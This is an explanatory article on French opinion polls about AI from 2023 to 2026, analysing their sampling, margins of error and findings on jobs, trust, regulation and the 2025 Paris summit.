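# French public opinion on AI in polls by Odoxa, Elabe, OpinionWay and Harris Interactive, 2023 to 2025

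## How the polls are made, and what they found in early 2023

French polling institutes were asking the public about artificial intelligence (AI) years before ChatGPT, but they began doing so regularly after OpenAI released the program in November 2022. They have since asked whether AI is a threat, what it will do to jobs, whether people trust it and who should regulate it. Four institutes, Odoxa, Elabe, OpinionWay and Harris Interactive France, produced many of the figures in circulation. In early 2023, Odoxa and Harris Interactive found French adults almost evenly split, with slightly more worried about AI than not.

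All four are private companies that poll for paying clients. Gaël Sliman and Céline Bracq founded Odoxa in 2014. It runs repeated surveys for media outlets and companies, including one on the economy for the business channel BFM Business. Bernard Sananès founded Elabe in 2015, and it works for broadcasters and public bodies. The Hauts-de-France region commissioned its AI poll of June 2026, according to *Près de deux Français sur trois utilisent des outils d'IA (Sondage)* (2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. OpinionWay dates from 2000 and was an early French specialist in online polling. Harris Interactive France belongs to Toluna, which runs online survey panels, and now publishes as Toluna Harris Interactive. The group's website also has reports from before the name change, including *L'intelligence artificielle dans le monde du travail* (2023), a survey on jobs from June 2023.

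### Quotas, margins and the polling law

Odoxa's survey for its *Baromètre de l'économie* (2023) used a typical method, although it was not about AI. Odoxa questioned 1,006 adults online on 26 and 27 April 2023. It divided the country by region and size of town, then set quotas for sex, age, level of education and occupation. The sponsors were BFM Business, the magazine *Challenges* and AGIPI, an association of savers and insurance holders.

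For a quota sample, the institute invites members of a panel, people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, rather than drawing names at random from the population. It sets a target for each group so that the sample will match the population on sex, age, occupation and region. Once enough retired people have answered, for example, it stops accepting them and waits for the groups that are still short. The institute then weights the answers to correct any remaining differences. If women make up 52% of adults but only 49% of respondents, each woman's answers count for 52/49, or about 1.06, and each man's for a little less than one.

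OpinionWay works in much the same way. Peretti-Watel and Didier (2024), in *Le recours à l'intelligence artificielle en santé*, describe its poll of 2,088 adults for the consultancy Deloitte. The poll used quotas, weighting and an online questionnaire that people filled in themselves. Panel members usually get a small reward.

Sponsors pay for the polls, so they have a say in what the institutes ask about. This doesn't necessarily bias the answers, but it helps explain why the French record on AI is patchy. A business channel wants questions about business, a region wants questions about its residents, and no sponsor has to repeat the previous year's questions.

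Odoxa and Harris Interactive publish a table of margins of error with their results. The margin of error is the range around a percentage within which the true figure would fall 95 times in 100 if the sample were random. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the formula is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a result near 50%, the margin is 3.1 points either way with 1,000 respondents and about 10 with 100.

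Quota samples do not meet the condition at the end of that definition. The formula measures the chance error in a random draw, but these samples are not random, because people who never joined a panel cannot take part and the chances of selection for those who did join are unknown. Lévy, Bartoli and Gouttefangeas (2023), in *Le regard des Français sur le développement de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, the Harris Interactive report on its February 2023 poll, acknowledge that the calculation belongs to random samples but say pollsters commonly accept it as a close approximation for quota samples. Odoxa's tables do not include this caveat. A published margin still helps discourage readers from overinterpreting a two-point difference, but it is probably best read as a minimum.

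Online panels have a further limitation for polls about AI, because everyone on them uses the internet and is comfortable enough with it to fill in questionnaires there. Quotas control the mix of ages and occupations, but not the mix of people who like technology and people who avoid it. Online polls therefore seem likely to understate unease about AI somewhat, particularly among older people, though their results don't show by how much.

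French law requires more disclosure for polls related to elections. Under a 1977 act, which Parliament tightened in 2016, an institute must file a notice with the national polling commission, the Commission des sondages, before publishing any poll on a subject linked directly or indirectly to electoral debate. The notice, which anyone may consult, must state how the institute chose its respondents, the conditions of the interviews, the weighting criteria, the share of people who did not answer and any reward respondents received. Harris Interactive filed one in March 2023 for *Intentions de vote pour les élections législatives anticipées* (2023), a poll on how people would vote if the president dissolved the National Assembly. It lists 2,345 respondents, of whom 2,108 were on the electoral register. A poll on whether AI is a danger normally falls outside the rule, so the institute and its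 sponsor decide how much to publish. Sometimes they publish a full set of slides with the question wording and every subgroup, and sometimes much less.

### The first readings after ChatGPT

At the start of 2023, most French people did not know what ChatGPT was. Ipsos, another polling institute, questioned 1,000 people between 6 and 9 January for *L'IA c'est quoi* (2023). Of these, 53% had never heard of ChatGPT and another 15% knew only the name. The remaining 32% had at least a vague idea of what it was. That share was 47% among people aged 18 to 34 and 20% among those aged 55 to 75. Opinions about AI from these months were therefore mostly based on what people had read or seen in films, or on products that they may not have thought of as AI.

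In early 2023, Odoxa asked whether AI was mainly a threat or mainly an opportunity, and 53% said a threat and 46% an opportunity. These figures come second-hand from Peretti-Watel and Didier, who mention them in passing in a note on AI in health care and do not give the poll's sponsor, dates, sample size or exact question. They also cite the title of Odoxa's report, *Un Français sur cinq a déjà utilisé ChatGPT*, which suggests that its main finding was that one in five French people had already used ChatGPT.

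The two shares add up to 99%, leaving about 1% without an answer, so the question almost certainly offered only two answers, with no "neither". If Odoxa used its customary sample of about 1,000, the margin of error on the 7-point gap would be roughly 6 points, and the lead for "threat" would only just exceed it. In 2017, 47% of the French had already told Odoxa that AI frightened them, according to the institute's *Baromètre de l'économie* (2026). The increase from 47% to 53% is suggestive, but being frightened of AI is different from judging it mainly a threat, and it would be rash to attribute the whole increase to ChatGPT.

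The Harris Interactive poll is far better documented, but its question covered AI only "in the field of information and communication". BFM Business and the communications consultancy Tilder sponsored it as the eleventh wave of a series on communication, and 1,013 adults answered online on 7 and 8 February 2023. Asked which of two statements was closer to their own view, 51% chose more risks than benefits, 46% chose more benefits than risks, and 3% gave no opinion.

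Lévy and colleagues describe the French as divided, with a short majority seeing more risks. The first half of that description is safer than the second. The 51% has a margin of about 3 points either way, so the true figure could be 48% or 54%. The margin on the gap between the two answers is wider still, because anyone who moves from one answer to the other changes the gap twice, once on each side. For two shares *a* and *b* from the same sample, it is

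1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²)/*n*).

For shares of 0.51 and 0.46 among 1,013 people, the top of the fraction is 0.97 − 0.0025 = 0.9675. Dividing by 1,013, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.061, or about 6 points. The lead for "more risks" was 5 points, so the true gap could range from an 11-point lead for risks to a 1-point lead for benefits. Neither side had a clear majority on these figures.

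The differences between groups are easier to trust, because many of them are large.

| Group | More benefits (%) | More risks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 46 | 51 |
| Men | 53 | 44 |
| Women | 40 | 56 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 47 | 50 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 57 | 41 |
| Aged 35 to 49 | 55 | 45 |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 44 | 50 |
| Aged 65 and over | 31 | 65 |
| Managers and professionals | 63 | 32 |
| Intermediate occupations | 51 | 48 |
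| Manual and clerical workers | 46 | 51 |
| Retired people | 34 | 62 |
| Feel very well informed about the news | 63 | 33 |
| Feel fairly well informed | 43 | 54 |
| Feel badly informed | 24 | 72 |

The difference between men and women is 13 points, and its margin of error is again about 6 points because each group makes up about half the sample. People aged 25 to 34 were the most favourable. The youngest adults, aged 18 to 24, were close to the national average at 47%, but that figure comes from perhaps 100 respondents and could easily be off by 10 points. The low figures for retired people and for those aged 65 and over describe largely the same people, so they shouldn't count as two findings.

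The widest gap, 39 points, is between people who feel very well informed about the news and those who feel badly informed. Information may reassure people, but respondents were describing themselves, and confidence, education and a comfortable job could all make people both feel better informed and like AI more.

Views also differed by party, though not along a line from left to right. Supporters of the older governing parties and of the president's camp were the most at ease with AI. Supporters of Les Républicains, the traditional conservative party, chose benefits most often (63%), followed by supporters of the Socialists (60%) and of Ensemble, President Macron's centrist coalition (56%). The share was lower among supporters of the radical-left La France insoumise (46%), the Greens (43%) and the far-right Rassemblement national (41%), and lowest among people with no party preference (39%).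 Lévy and colleagues do not give the size of these groups, and some must be small. If two of them had 100 members each, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 14 points. The 22-point gap between Les Républicains and the Rassemblement national would exceed that, but the gaps among the three parties between 41% and 46% would be too small to rank them.

All these percentages also depend on how Harris Interactive phrased the answers, which included examples in brackets. The examples of benefits were fewer errors, data storage capacity and easier access to information. Those for risks were a lack of transparency, no control over the source of information, fake news and job cuts. In February 2023, many respondents must never have thought about the matter. The examples would have helped them answer, but also supplied reasons they might not have come up with themselves.

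The two lists are also uneven, with four risks and three benefits, and storage capacity is a minor benefit compared with the risk of losing one's job. Job cuts are an odd example in a question about information, since someone who finds AI useful for looking things up but fears for their job could reasonably have picked "more risks". The wording probably pushed some answers towards risk, and a switch from risks to benefits by just 2.5% of respondents would have erased the 5-point lead. To measure the effect, Harris Interactive would have had to show the examples to only half the sample, but the report contains only one version of the question.

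The OpinionWay poll for Deloitte, conducted from 10 to 18 November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, suggests how much the available answers affect the results. Asked what AI in health care was above all, only 19% of respondents said a danger, 20% said a revolutionary technology to develop, and 60% chose the middle answer, a technological advance that needs close control. Health care is a special case, and the middle answer is easy to agree with, but many of the people who are counted as seeing a threat when they have only two options may hold a similar view. Elabe's poll of June 2026, which offered a "neither" option, is also relevant here.

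Peretti-Watel and Didier sorted that poll's respondents into four profiles, from enthusiasts (21%) to people who rejected AI in health care (19%). The profiles did not differ significantly in education or income. Attitudes to vaccines and pharmaceutical companies had the closest link with the profiles, ahead of age and sex. Among enthusiasts, 90% trusted vaccines, compared with 65% of those who rejected AI. Peretti-Watel and Didier interpret this as distrust of the companies and politicians who speak in the name of science, more than distrust of science. Harris Interactive found a wide gap between managers and manual or clerical workers, but it asked about a different use of AI and did not separate the effect of occupation from those of age and sex, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

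## Jobs: Harris Interactive in June 2023 and Odoxa in late 2024

In June 2023, French people of working age were more worried than hopeful about what AI would do to work. Harris Interactive surveyed 1,000 people aged 18 to 65 online for the news agency AEF from 16 to 19 June. Toluna Harris reported that 51% saw AI mainly as a danger for the world of work in general, 37% mainly as an opportunity and 12% as neither. The margin of error on that 14-point lead is about 6 points, so the lead is much more certain than the narrow one for "more risks" in the February poll.

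When Harris Interactive named ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney as examples, 84% of respondents recognised this type of software, though only 46% said they knew very well what it was. From a list of ten factors, 55% put AI among the three that would most affect work over the next five years, slightly ahead of inflation (52%). Only 23% put it among the top three for the previous five years.

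The balance between danger and opportunity depended heavily on whom the question was about.

| AI's effect on | Mainly an opportunity (%) | Neither (%) | Mainly a danger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world of work | 37 | 12 | 51 |
| Employers | 61 | 12 | 27 |
| Employees | 31 | 12 | 57 |
| The respondent's own career | 31 | 31 | 38 |

Most people thought that AI would be good for employers and bad for employees. Fewer saw a danger to their own career than to employees in general, but the share who saw an opportunity was 31% in both cases. More people chose "neither" when asked about their own career. That share reached 42% among people aged 50 to 65, perhaps because many of them expected to retire before AI changed much. Among those aged 18 to 24, it was 20%, and the rest split evenly between danger and opportunity.

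Most respondents agreed both that AI can eliminate jobs and that it can improve companies' processes. The first statement drew 82% agreement and the second 77%, so at least 59% must have agreed with both. And 69% thought AI could lead to new skills and occupations. The 82% may include people who don't expect a net loss of jobs, since someone who expects AI to destroy a few jobs and create many more could still agree that it "can" eliminate jobs.

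Harris Interactive also asked about twelve occupations.

| Occupation | Mainly an opportunity (%) | Mainly a danger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists and researchers | 48 | 33 |
| IT specialists and coders | 42 | 39 |
| Health professionals | 40 | 37 |
| Banking and insurance staff | 31 | 47 |
| Lawyers and notaries | 28 | 42 |
| Teachers | 27 | 51 |
| Journalists | 25 | 49 |
| Artists | 23 | 44 |
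| Craftspeople | 22 | 37 |
| Civil servants | 22 | 49 |
| Clerical and service staff | 20 | 55 |
| Manual workers | 19 | 44 |

Scientists and researchers are the only group for whom opportunity has a clear lead over danger. The 3-point leads for coders and health professionals are within the margin of error. Clerical and service staff, whom French statistics call *employés*, came out worst. Respondents saw less danger for manual workers than for teachers, which suggests that many were thinking of AI as something that writes and answers questions, not as a factory robot. But these are mostly guesses about other people's jobs, since everyone rated all twelve groups.

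Toluna Harris titled its report "divided but mostly hostile". "Hostile" seems too strong, because 48% wanted to start or continue using AI at work or at home. The title also refers to "the French", but the sample excludes people over 65, who are roughly a quarter of adults. Excluding them makes sense for questions about careers, but it probably lowers the national share that saw a danger for work. If they had answered like those aged 50 to 65, of whom 56% saw a danger, the overall share would have been about one point higher. If 65% of them had seen a danger, matching the share that saw more risks in the February poll, it would have been three to four points higher.

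The lack of older respondents matters more for the questions that went beyond work. Large majorities were concerned about fake content (85%) and breaches of privacy (84%) and copyright (84%). The question described these as dangers, so high figures were likely. The share who were "very" concerned is more informative. It was 44% for both fake content and privacy, and 49% for both among people aged 50 to 65.

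On France's place in the world economy, 53% saw AI as a danger because it could make the country dependent on the powers that dominate the market, such as the United States and China. The other 41% who gave an answer said AI could make France more competitive and innovative. No group stood out on this question, whereas on work the young were clearly more favourable than the old. Worry about foreign dependence therefore seems to be separate from worry about one's own job.

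### Does using AI change people's minds?

The widest divide in the June survey was between the 22% who had used AI at work and everyone else. Among these users, 61% saw AI as an opportunity for the world of work and 33% saw it as a danger. For the other 78%, the totals imply about 30% for "opportunity", calculated as (37 − 0.22 × 61)/0.78, and about 56% for "danger". The gap in "opportunity" is thus about 31 points, with a margin of error of around 7 points. Age can't explain all of it, because even among people aged 18 to 24 only 46% saw an opportunity.

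Using AI might well change someone's opinion. A person who has only read about it has to imagine what it will do to their job, while someone who has used it to draft letters for a month knows which parts of the work it does well, where it makes mistakes and how much is left for them to do.

The same gap could also appear without anyone changing their mind, if people who already favoured AI started using it first. With fixed opinions, 61% of users would see an opportunity if about 36% of the people who saw one had tried AI at work, compared with 14% of the rest. Those rates are quite plausible. In the same survey, only 30% of people who had never used AI wanted to start.

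Occupation could also link AI use and optimism without either causing the other, since some jobs suit AI much better than others. In late 2024, Odoxa found that 41% of people working in IT used AI in their jobs, compared with 8% of field staff. A programmer might use AI because it writes code, and be optimistic because programmers are in demand.

A single survey measures use and opinion at the same time, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Pollsters would need to question the same people before and after they started using AI, and compare them with similar people who didn't start. An even better test would be for an employer to give the tools to a randomly chosen half of its staff and survey everyone some months later.

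In the June 2023 poll, people who used AI at work were more likely than non-users to agree that it can improve processes (87% against 73%) and lead to new skills and occupations (80% against 66%). Almost equal shares of users (80%) and non-users (82%) agreed that AI can eliminate jobs. For their own careers, 54% of users saw an opportunity, compared with about 25% of the rest, but the shares seeing a danger were much closer, at 33% and about 39%. If using AI does change opinion, it seems to make people more hopeful without making them much less afraid.

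The divide was still there two years later. Non-users were especially critical of AI in May 2025, according to *Les enjeux du numérique et du développement de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (Gérard, Reich and Riedler, 2025). In July 2025, OpinionWay surveyed 509 French office workers for Cegid, which sells business software with AI features. It found that 72% of users had only positive feelings about AI in their job, while 55% of non-users had only negative ones (*The adoption of artificial intelligence by office workers*, 2025).

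Enthusiasm alone may not determine who uses AI. In the Cegid survey, 58% of the French office workers had used it at work, but the share was 80% in companies that employees described as committed to AI. Some people presumably start because their employer provides the tools. This is weak evidence, though, as keen users may also overstate their employer's commitment.

### Odoxa's study and the claim that AI creates jobs

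Odoxa surveyed more than 2,000 people from the French workforce in October and November 2024 for Artefact, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI. Artefact published the results on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit on AI. According to Artefact's *Le Futur du Travail avec l’IA* (2025), 12% of employees used AI in their work and 92% of those users were satisfied with it.

The difference between the 22% in June 2023 and the 12% in late 2024 doesn't show a fall, because Harris Interactive counted people who had ever used AI at work, while Odoxa counted current users. The 92% satisfaction figure excludes people who tried AI and gave it up, so it leaves out many of those most likely to be disappointed. Only 17% of non-users opposed AI on principle.

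In its press release, Artefact (2025) announced that AI "is currently creating more jobs than it eliminates", citing the finding that 25% of employees reported new roles. That figure can't support the claim by itself, because it leaves out employees who reported job losses. In the full study, 25% told Odoxa that the adoption of AI had created more jobs than it destroyed in their department, 20% said it had destroyed more than it created, and 55% reported no change or gave no answer.

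The percentages also describe a different group from the one in the press release. Odoxa questioned 1,028 users of AI, not employees in general. Since 12% of 2,000 people is only 240, it must have recruited many of these users on purpose. With 1,028 respondents, the margin of error on the 5-point lead is about 4 points, so the lead is probably real among users, but small.

Even a solid lead would not show that AI creates more jobs than it eliminates, because Odoxa counted opinions, not jobs. A department that gained one post and one that lost fifty would each produce one answer. Anyone who had already lost their job would no longer be in the department to report it. Slower hiring is also easy to miss. Some managers Artefact interviewed for the study said that AI had held back recruitment, which reduces employment without destroying any existing post.

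In the same study, 59% of users said that AI created jobs in their company, and 49% said that their company had needed new positions to make AI work, but neither figure measures the balance between jobs created and lost. In companies that had invested in their own AI, 50% of users saw more jobs created than destroyed, compared with 12% in companies that had not. Companies with money to invest may have been growing and hiring anyway, so AI may not be the cause.

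The French Treasury (DG Trésor) is more cautious than Artefact. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect on employment, partly because companies' use of AI is still modest. It describes early signs of harm, including layoffs in finance and IT and a slowdown in employment among young workers, but adds that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons.

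In the press release, Vincent Luciani, Artefact's chief executive, also gives a much gloomier figure, saying that two-thirds of employees still see AI as a threat. He doesn't give the exact percentage or the wording of the question. The figure can't be compared with the 51% from June 2023, because the question may not have offered a "neither" option, and leaving that out would push the figure up.

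### Fear for jobs since 2024

The Treasury also cites the *Baromètre du numérique* 2025, in which 62% of French people thought that AI put jobs at risk. This survey has the best sample of those discussed here. The telecoms regulator Arcep, which publishes it with other public bodies, reports that the research centre Crédoc questioned 4,066 people aged 12 and over. Crédoc interviewed 601 of them by telephone. These were adults who had little access to digital technology or were not comfortable using it, a group that online panels largely miss.

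The 62% could date from 2024 or 2025, because "Baromètre 2025" could refer to either of two surveys. Crédoc did the interviews for the 2025 edition in July and August 2024, but Arcep's *Baromètre du numérique* (2026) draws on a survey from June 2025.

In the Cegid survey, 50% of French office workers thought that AI would make certain jobs obsolete, compared with 42% in each of Spain, Germany and Portugal. OpinionWay attributed the more negative mood in France to a "cultural mistrust". Differences between the samples may also explain it. In France, 38% of respondents worked for companies with at least 5,000 employees, compared with 4% to 6% in the other three countries, and French employees of large companies were among the least interested in using AI.

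In March 2026, OpinionWay asked workers about AI's effect on their own jobs, in a poll for Kelio, a supplier of human resources software. Among 589 people in work, 42% felt that AI threatened their job in the long term and 58% felt protected, according to *L’intelligence artificielle et les ressources humaines en entreprise* (2026). In a separate telephone survey of 306 human resources managers, only 22% felt threatened.

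The Kelio answer options tied each feeling to an estimate of how many of a person's tasks AI could do. "Rather threatened" meant nearly half of them, and "very threatened" meant almost all. People who thought AI could do half their work but felt safe, perhaps because their employer was short of staff, had no suitable option.

The two questions can't be used to tell whether fear has grown or fallen since 2023, because only the 2023 question let people choose "neither", and 31% did. The 42% is higher than the 38% of all respondents who saw a danger for their own career in 2023, but lower than the 55% among those who took a side. OpinionWay had not asked its own question before, so it has no earlier figure to compare.

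Placed in order of date, the main figures on jobs appear to show a steady decline in fear.

| Survey | Who answered | What they thought | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toluna Harris, June 2023 | People aged 18 to 65 | AI can eliminate jobs | 82 |
| *Baromètre du numérique*, 2024 or 2025 | People aged 12 and over | AI puts jobs at risk | 62 |
| OpinionWay for Cegid, July 2025 | Office workers | AI will make certain jobs obsolete | 50 |
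| OpinionWay for Kelio, March 2026 | People in work | AI threatens my own job | 42 |

Differences between the questions may explain the entire decline. Feeling personally threatened is a much stronger statement than agreeing that AI "can" eliminate jobs. The Cegid respondents could tick several items on a list of possible effects, and people often leave out items they would have agreed with if asked about each one separately. Even within the June 2023 survey, the share was 82% for the general statement about job losses and 38% for danger to one's own career, a larger gap than between the top and bottom of this table.

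## Trust, regulation and the Paris summit: OpinionWay and Harris Interactive, 2024 and 2025

French people's trust in AI depends heavily on the task. In 2024, most adults trusted it to spot errors or write a text, but only about a third trusted it to drive a car or prescribe medicines. OpinionWay asked these questions for *Le Baromètre de l'esprit critique*, a yearly survey on critical thinking from Universcience, the public body that runs two science museums in Paris. The 2024 edition, the third, had AI as its special subject. The press kit doesn't give the sample size or dates, but the previous edition, OpinionWay's *Baromètre de l'esprit critique 2023* (2023), surveyed 2,048 adults, so the 2024 edition probably had about 2,000 respondents and a margin of error of about 2 points.

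| Task | Trust AI to do it (%) |
|---|---|
| Detect errors | 75 |
| Analyse large amounts of data | 73 |
| Find information | 70 |
| Write a text | 64 |
| Make a medical diagnosis | 41 |
| Drive a car | 34 |
| Prescribe medicines | 33 |
| Fly a plane | 28 |
| Decide court cases | 25 |

The largest drop, 23 points, is between writing a text and making a diagnosis. Universcience's explanation is that people are wary where someone has to answer for the decision. Another possible reason is that anyone can check a text before using it, but a passenger can't check a pilot's decisions in mid-air. The table fits both explanations, because the tasks where mistakes do most harm are also among the hardest to check.

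The survey's infographic, which a government website also carries as Universcience's *Les Français et l'intelligence artificielle*, has a panel showing that 75% of people aged 18 to 24 call AI a major technological revolution and that a majority of them trust generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request. These results are easy to misquote as describing all respondents, of whom 61% saw a major revolution. The Ministère de la Culture's *L'esprit critique en questions* (2024) correctly gives the overall figure as six in ten. People aged 18 to 24 were also twice as likely to have used generative AI (46%, against 23% of all respondents).

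19% thought AI applications were "perfectly reliable", and 69% thought they were not. The infographic omits the word "perfectly", which makes the result look worse than it is, because people can consider something reliable without considering it perfectly reliable. Among those who used generative AI, 78% wondered about its reliability and 80% compared its answers with other sources.

OpinionWay also asked whom people trusted to assess AI's risks and benefits. Scientists came first (68%), followed by science museums and centres (59%), science journalists (56%), big technology companies (29%) and elected politicians (22%). A museum body paid for the poll, which may have slightly inflated the museums' score, but this is a less likely explanation for the low scores of companies and politicians.

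According to a government body for digital inclusion, 56% of French people do not trust AI. The figure comes from the 2025 edition of Arcep's *Baromètre du numérique*, conducted in summer 2024. It is probably higher than an online poll would have found, because the survey included telephone interviews with people less at ease with digital technology.

The 56% figure for overall distrust is consistent with the Universcience results. Someone who would let AI check their spelling but not decide a court case has to give one answer when asked whether they trust AI in general, and many such people will answer "no". If 75% trust AI to detect errors and 56% distrust it overall, at least 31% must do both, assuming both figures hold for the same population.

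Other general questions gave more favourable results. In June 2023, 51% said they trusted AI and 43% said they did not, according to the polling institute Viavoice (2023), which noted a decline since 2018–2020. In Ipsos' *Vivre avec l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), published in January 2025, 66% trusted the opportunities and solutions that AI would bring and 60% feared its impact on the world they lived in, so at least 26% must have agreed with both statements. The increase from 43% to 56% is not reliable evidence of growing distrust, because the polls came from different institutes and used different age ranges and methods.

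### AI as a source of news

In October 2025, 8% of people aged 15 and over used conversational AI, such as ChatGPT, to follow the news, while 58% watched television news bulletins. OpinionWay surveyed 1,721 people from 2 to 8 October for the think tank La villa numeris. According to La villa numeris' *Médias & IA* (2025), 74% of those who got news from AI were under 35, and 85% were satisfied with the results, though only 26% were very satisfied.

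The 85% describes a small group who chose to use AI for news and kept doing so. They make up 8% of the sample, or roughly 140 people, so the margin of error is about 6 points. Satisfied users amount to only 7% of the population, and La villa numeris reports that trust is low among non-users. Universcience's *Le Baromètre de l'esprit critique* (2025) similarly found that 8% of people, and 19% of those aged 18 to 24, used AI as a source on scientific subjects.

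Distrust is strongest in politics. In September 2026, 81% of respondents did not trust political information produced by AI, according to Le Laboratoire de la République's *Présidentielle 2027 les Français face à l'IA* (2026). Trust was 34% among people under 35 and 5% among those aged 65 and over. In 2024, by contrast, 70% trusted AI to find information. People may accept AI as a search engine without wanting it to write about candidates.

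### The Paris summit and the Cluster17 polls

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Around sixty countries signed its declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The signatories stressed wide access to AI, openness and transparency, competition, good effects on work, and limits on AI's environmental cost. They gave less attention to catastrophic risks than participants had at the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul.

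The polling institute Cluster17 questioned 1,543 people for the magazine *Le Point* from 4 to 7 February 2025. In its *Le regard des Français sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), 74% wanted to regulate the development of AI, 14% wanted to let it develop freely and 5% wanted to prevent it. Cluster17 had asked 2,242 adults the same question on 15 and 16 April 2023 for *Regard des Français sur le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023). Then, 80% chose regulation, 6% free development and 8% prevention.

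Chance alone is unlikely to explain these changes. The margin of error on a change between two separate samples is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

The share choosing regulation fell by 6 points, from 80% to 74%. The margin of error for that change is 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/2,242 + 0.74 × 0.26/1,543), or about 3 points. The share choosing free development rose by 8 points, with a margin of 2. Support for regulation remained very high, but supporters of free development went from slightly fewer than supporters of a ban to nearly three times as many.

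Most of this shift seems to have happened in the centre and on the right.

| Voters | Leave free, 2023 (%) | Leave free, 2025 (%) | Regulate, 2023 (%) | Regulate, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| La France insoumise | 5 | 5 | 85 | 84 |
| Greens | 5 | 7 | 89 | 81 |
| Socialists | 3 | 8 | 95 | 87 |
| Macron's party | 7 | 16 | 86 | 74 |
| Les Républicains | 8 | 24 | 86 | 67 |
| Rassemblement national | 4 | 19 | 77 | 65 |
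| Reconquête (far right) | 8 | 32 | 78 | 46 |

The groups of voters in each row differ between the two polls, because Cluster17 classified people by their 2022 presidential vote in the first and their 2024 European vote in the second. The Socialists won less than 2% of the vote in 2022 and about 14% in 2024, so their two figures describe very different electorates. Some groups are also small, especially Reconquête's. Still, the contrast between La France insoumise, whose voters' figures did not change, and the Rassemblement national is probably too large to be explained by the change in classification.

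Growing familiarity with AI can't fully explain the shift in views on regulation. The share who said they knew what AI and programs like ChatGPT were rose from 67% to 79% (the 2025 report wrongly gives this 12-point rise as 2 points). But La France insoumise voters, whose views on regulation did not change, were more likely to have used AI software than Rassemblement national voters (63% compared with 50%). General attitudes to state intervention may matter more than experience with the technology.

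The polls' 2023 and 2025 results on whether AI is progress also can't show a trend, because the questions offered different answers. In 2023, 8% called AI progress for humanity, while 51% said it was both progress and a danger. The 2025 question had no "both" option. It offered progress, a threat or neither, and 49% chose progress and 25% a threat.

Cluster17 also asked whether AI was an opportunity or a threat in five areas. For medicine, 76% saw an opportunity and 7% a threat, while for information only 16% saw an opportunity and 60% a threat. Far more people saw an opportunity in medicine than the 33% who would trust AI to prescribe a drug, presumably because many expect AI to help doctors and researchers but still want a doctor to make the decision.

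These polls can't show whether the summit changed anyone's mind. Cluster17's interviews ended three days before it opened, so the changes since 2023 had already happened. To find an effect, an institute would have needed to ask the same question shortly before and after the summit. Harris Interactive asked different questions in its poll three months later.

### Harris Interactive in May 2025

Harris Interactive questioned 1,025 adults online from 5 to 7 May 2025 for Google and Euralia, a public affairs consultancy. Gérard and colleagues report that 47% thought AI had a positive effect on French society, 37% thought it had a negative one, and 16% did not know. The margin of error on the 10-point lead is about 6 points. Respondents were much more positive about AI's effect on French companies, which 60% considered positive and 25% negative. More respondents also saw a positive effect on society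 from digital technology in general (63%) than from AI.

Regular users and non-users gave almost opposite answers about society.

| Group | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | Don't know (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 47 | 37 | 16 |
| Regular users of AI | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Non-users | 16 | 60 | 24 |
| Men | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| Women | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Aged 65 and over | 39 | 42 | 19 |

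Regular users are people who said they used AI often, at work or in daily life. The table leaves out occasional users and compares only the two ends of the scale, which makes the public look more polarised than it was. As in the 2023 jobs survey, the gap doesn't show that using AI changed people's opinions.

The share who saw a positive effect was 21 points higher among the youngest adults than among the oldest, but the share who saw a negative effect was only 7 points lower. Most of the difference arose because older people were more likely to have no opinion. Similarly, men and women differed by 15 points on "positive" and by 5 on "negative", and women were twice as likely not to know. Describing older people or women as hostile to AI would therefore go too far. On AI's effects in health and medical research, the oldest group was the most favourable, with 82% seeing positive effects, against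 70% of those aged 18 to 24.

Google has a direct interest in how Europe regulates and invests in AI, and one of the questions seems worded in AI's favor. Asked whether they agreed or disagreed that AI was "indispensable" for France to remain economically competitive, 73% of respondents agreed, but people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. When Cluster17 made respondents choose in February, 27% said that France should invest in AI as a priority, and 73% said that other sectors mattered more. Many people could think both that AI is indispensable to competitiveness and that other sectors matter more without contradicting themselves.

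Some later commentary overstated the Harris results. Confrontations Europe's *Les Français et l'IA* (2025) presents as a consensus among citizens that 93% wanted European policy to encourage teaching the responsible use of AI. Harris Interactive asked this only of people who already favoured compulsory AI modules in schools or company training. Since 70% of all respondents favoured them in company training, at least 70% of the sample was asked the question. The result therefore establishes support from only about 65% of the whole public, which is still a clear majority.

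### Ranking regulation and supporting it

Measured support for regulating AI can be 46% or 85%, depending on the survey. Much of the difference seems to come from the answer options respondents were given.

| Survey | What respondents had to do | Result for regulation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster17, April 2023 | Choose between freedom, regulation and prevention | 80 |
| Ifop, May 2023 | Say whether they favoured binding state rules on generative AI | 68 |
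| Universcience, 2024 | Say whether regulation was necessary | 85 |
| Cluster17, February 2025 | Choose between freedom, regulation and prevention | 74 |
| Harris Interactive, May 2025 | Name up to three priorities for the European Union (EU) | 46 |
| Harris Interactive, May 2025 | Choose one of four statements on EU policy | 52 |

The 46% is the lowest figure because Harris Interactive asked respondents to choose their first, second and third priorities from nine things the EU could do about AI. Stronger regulation "for ethical and safe AI" led with 46%, including 20% who put it first. Investment in research followed with 37%, and technological sovereignty in the face of foreign giants with 34%. Regulation was above the nine-item average of about 29%, but no item dominated.

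The 54% who left regulation out could include people who strongly support it but chose research, sovereignty and training, people who think the EU's existing rules are good enough, and people who want no rules at all. The ranking can't separate these groups, but unlike a yes-or-no question, it shows how regulation competes with other priorities for political attention.

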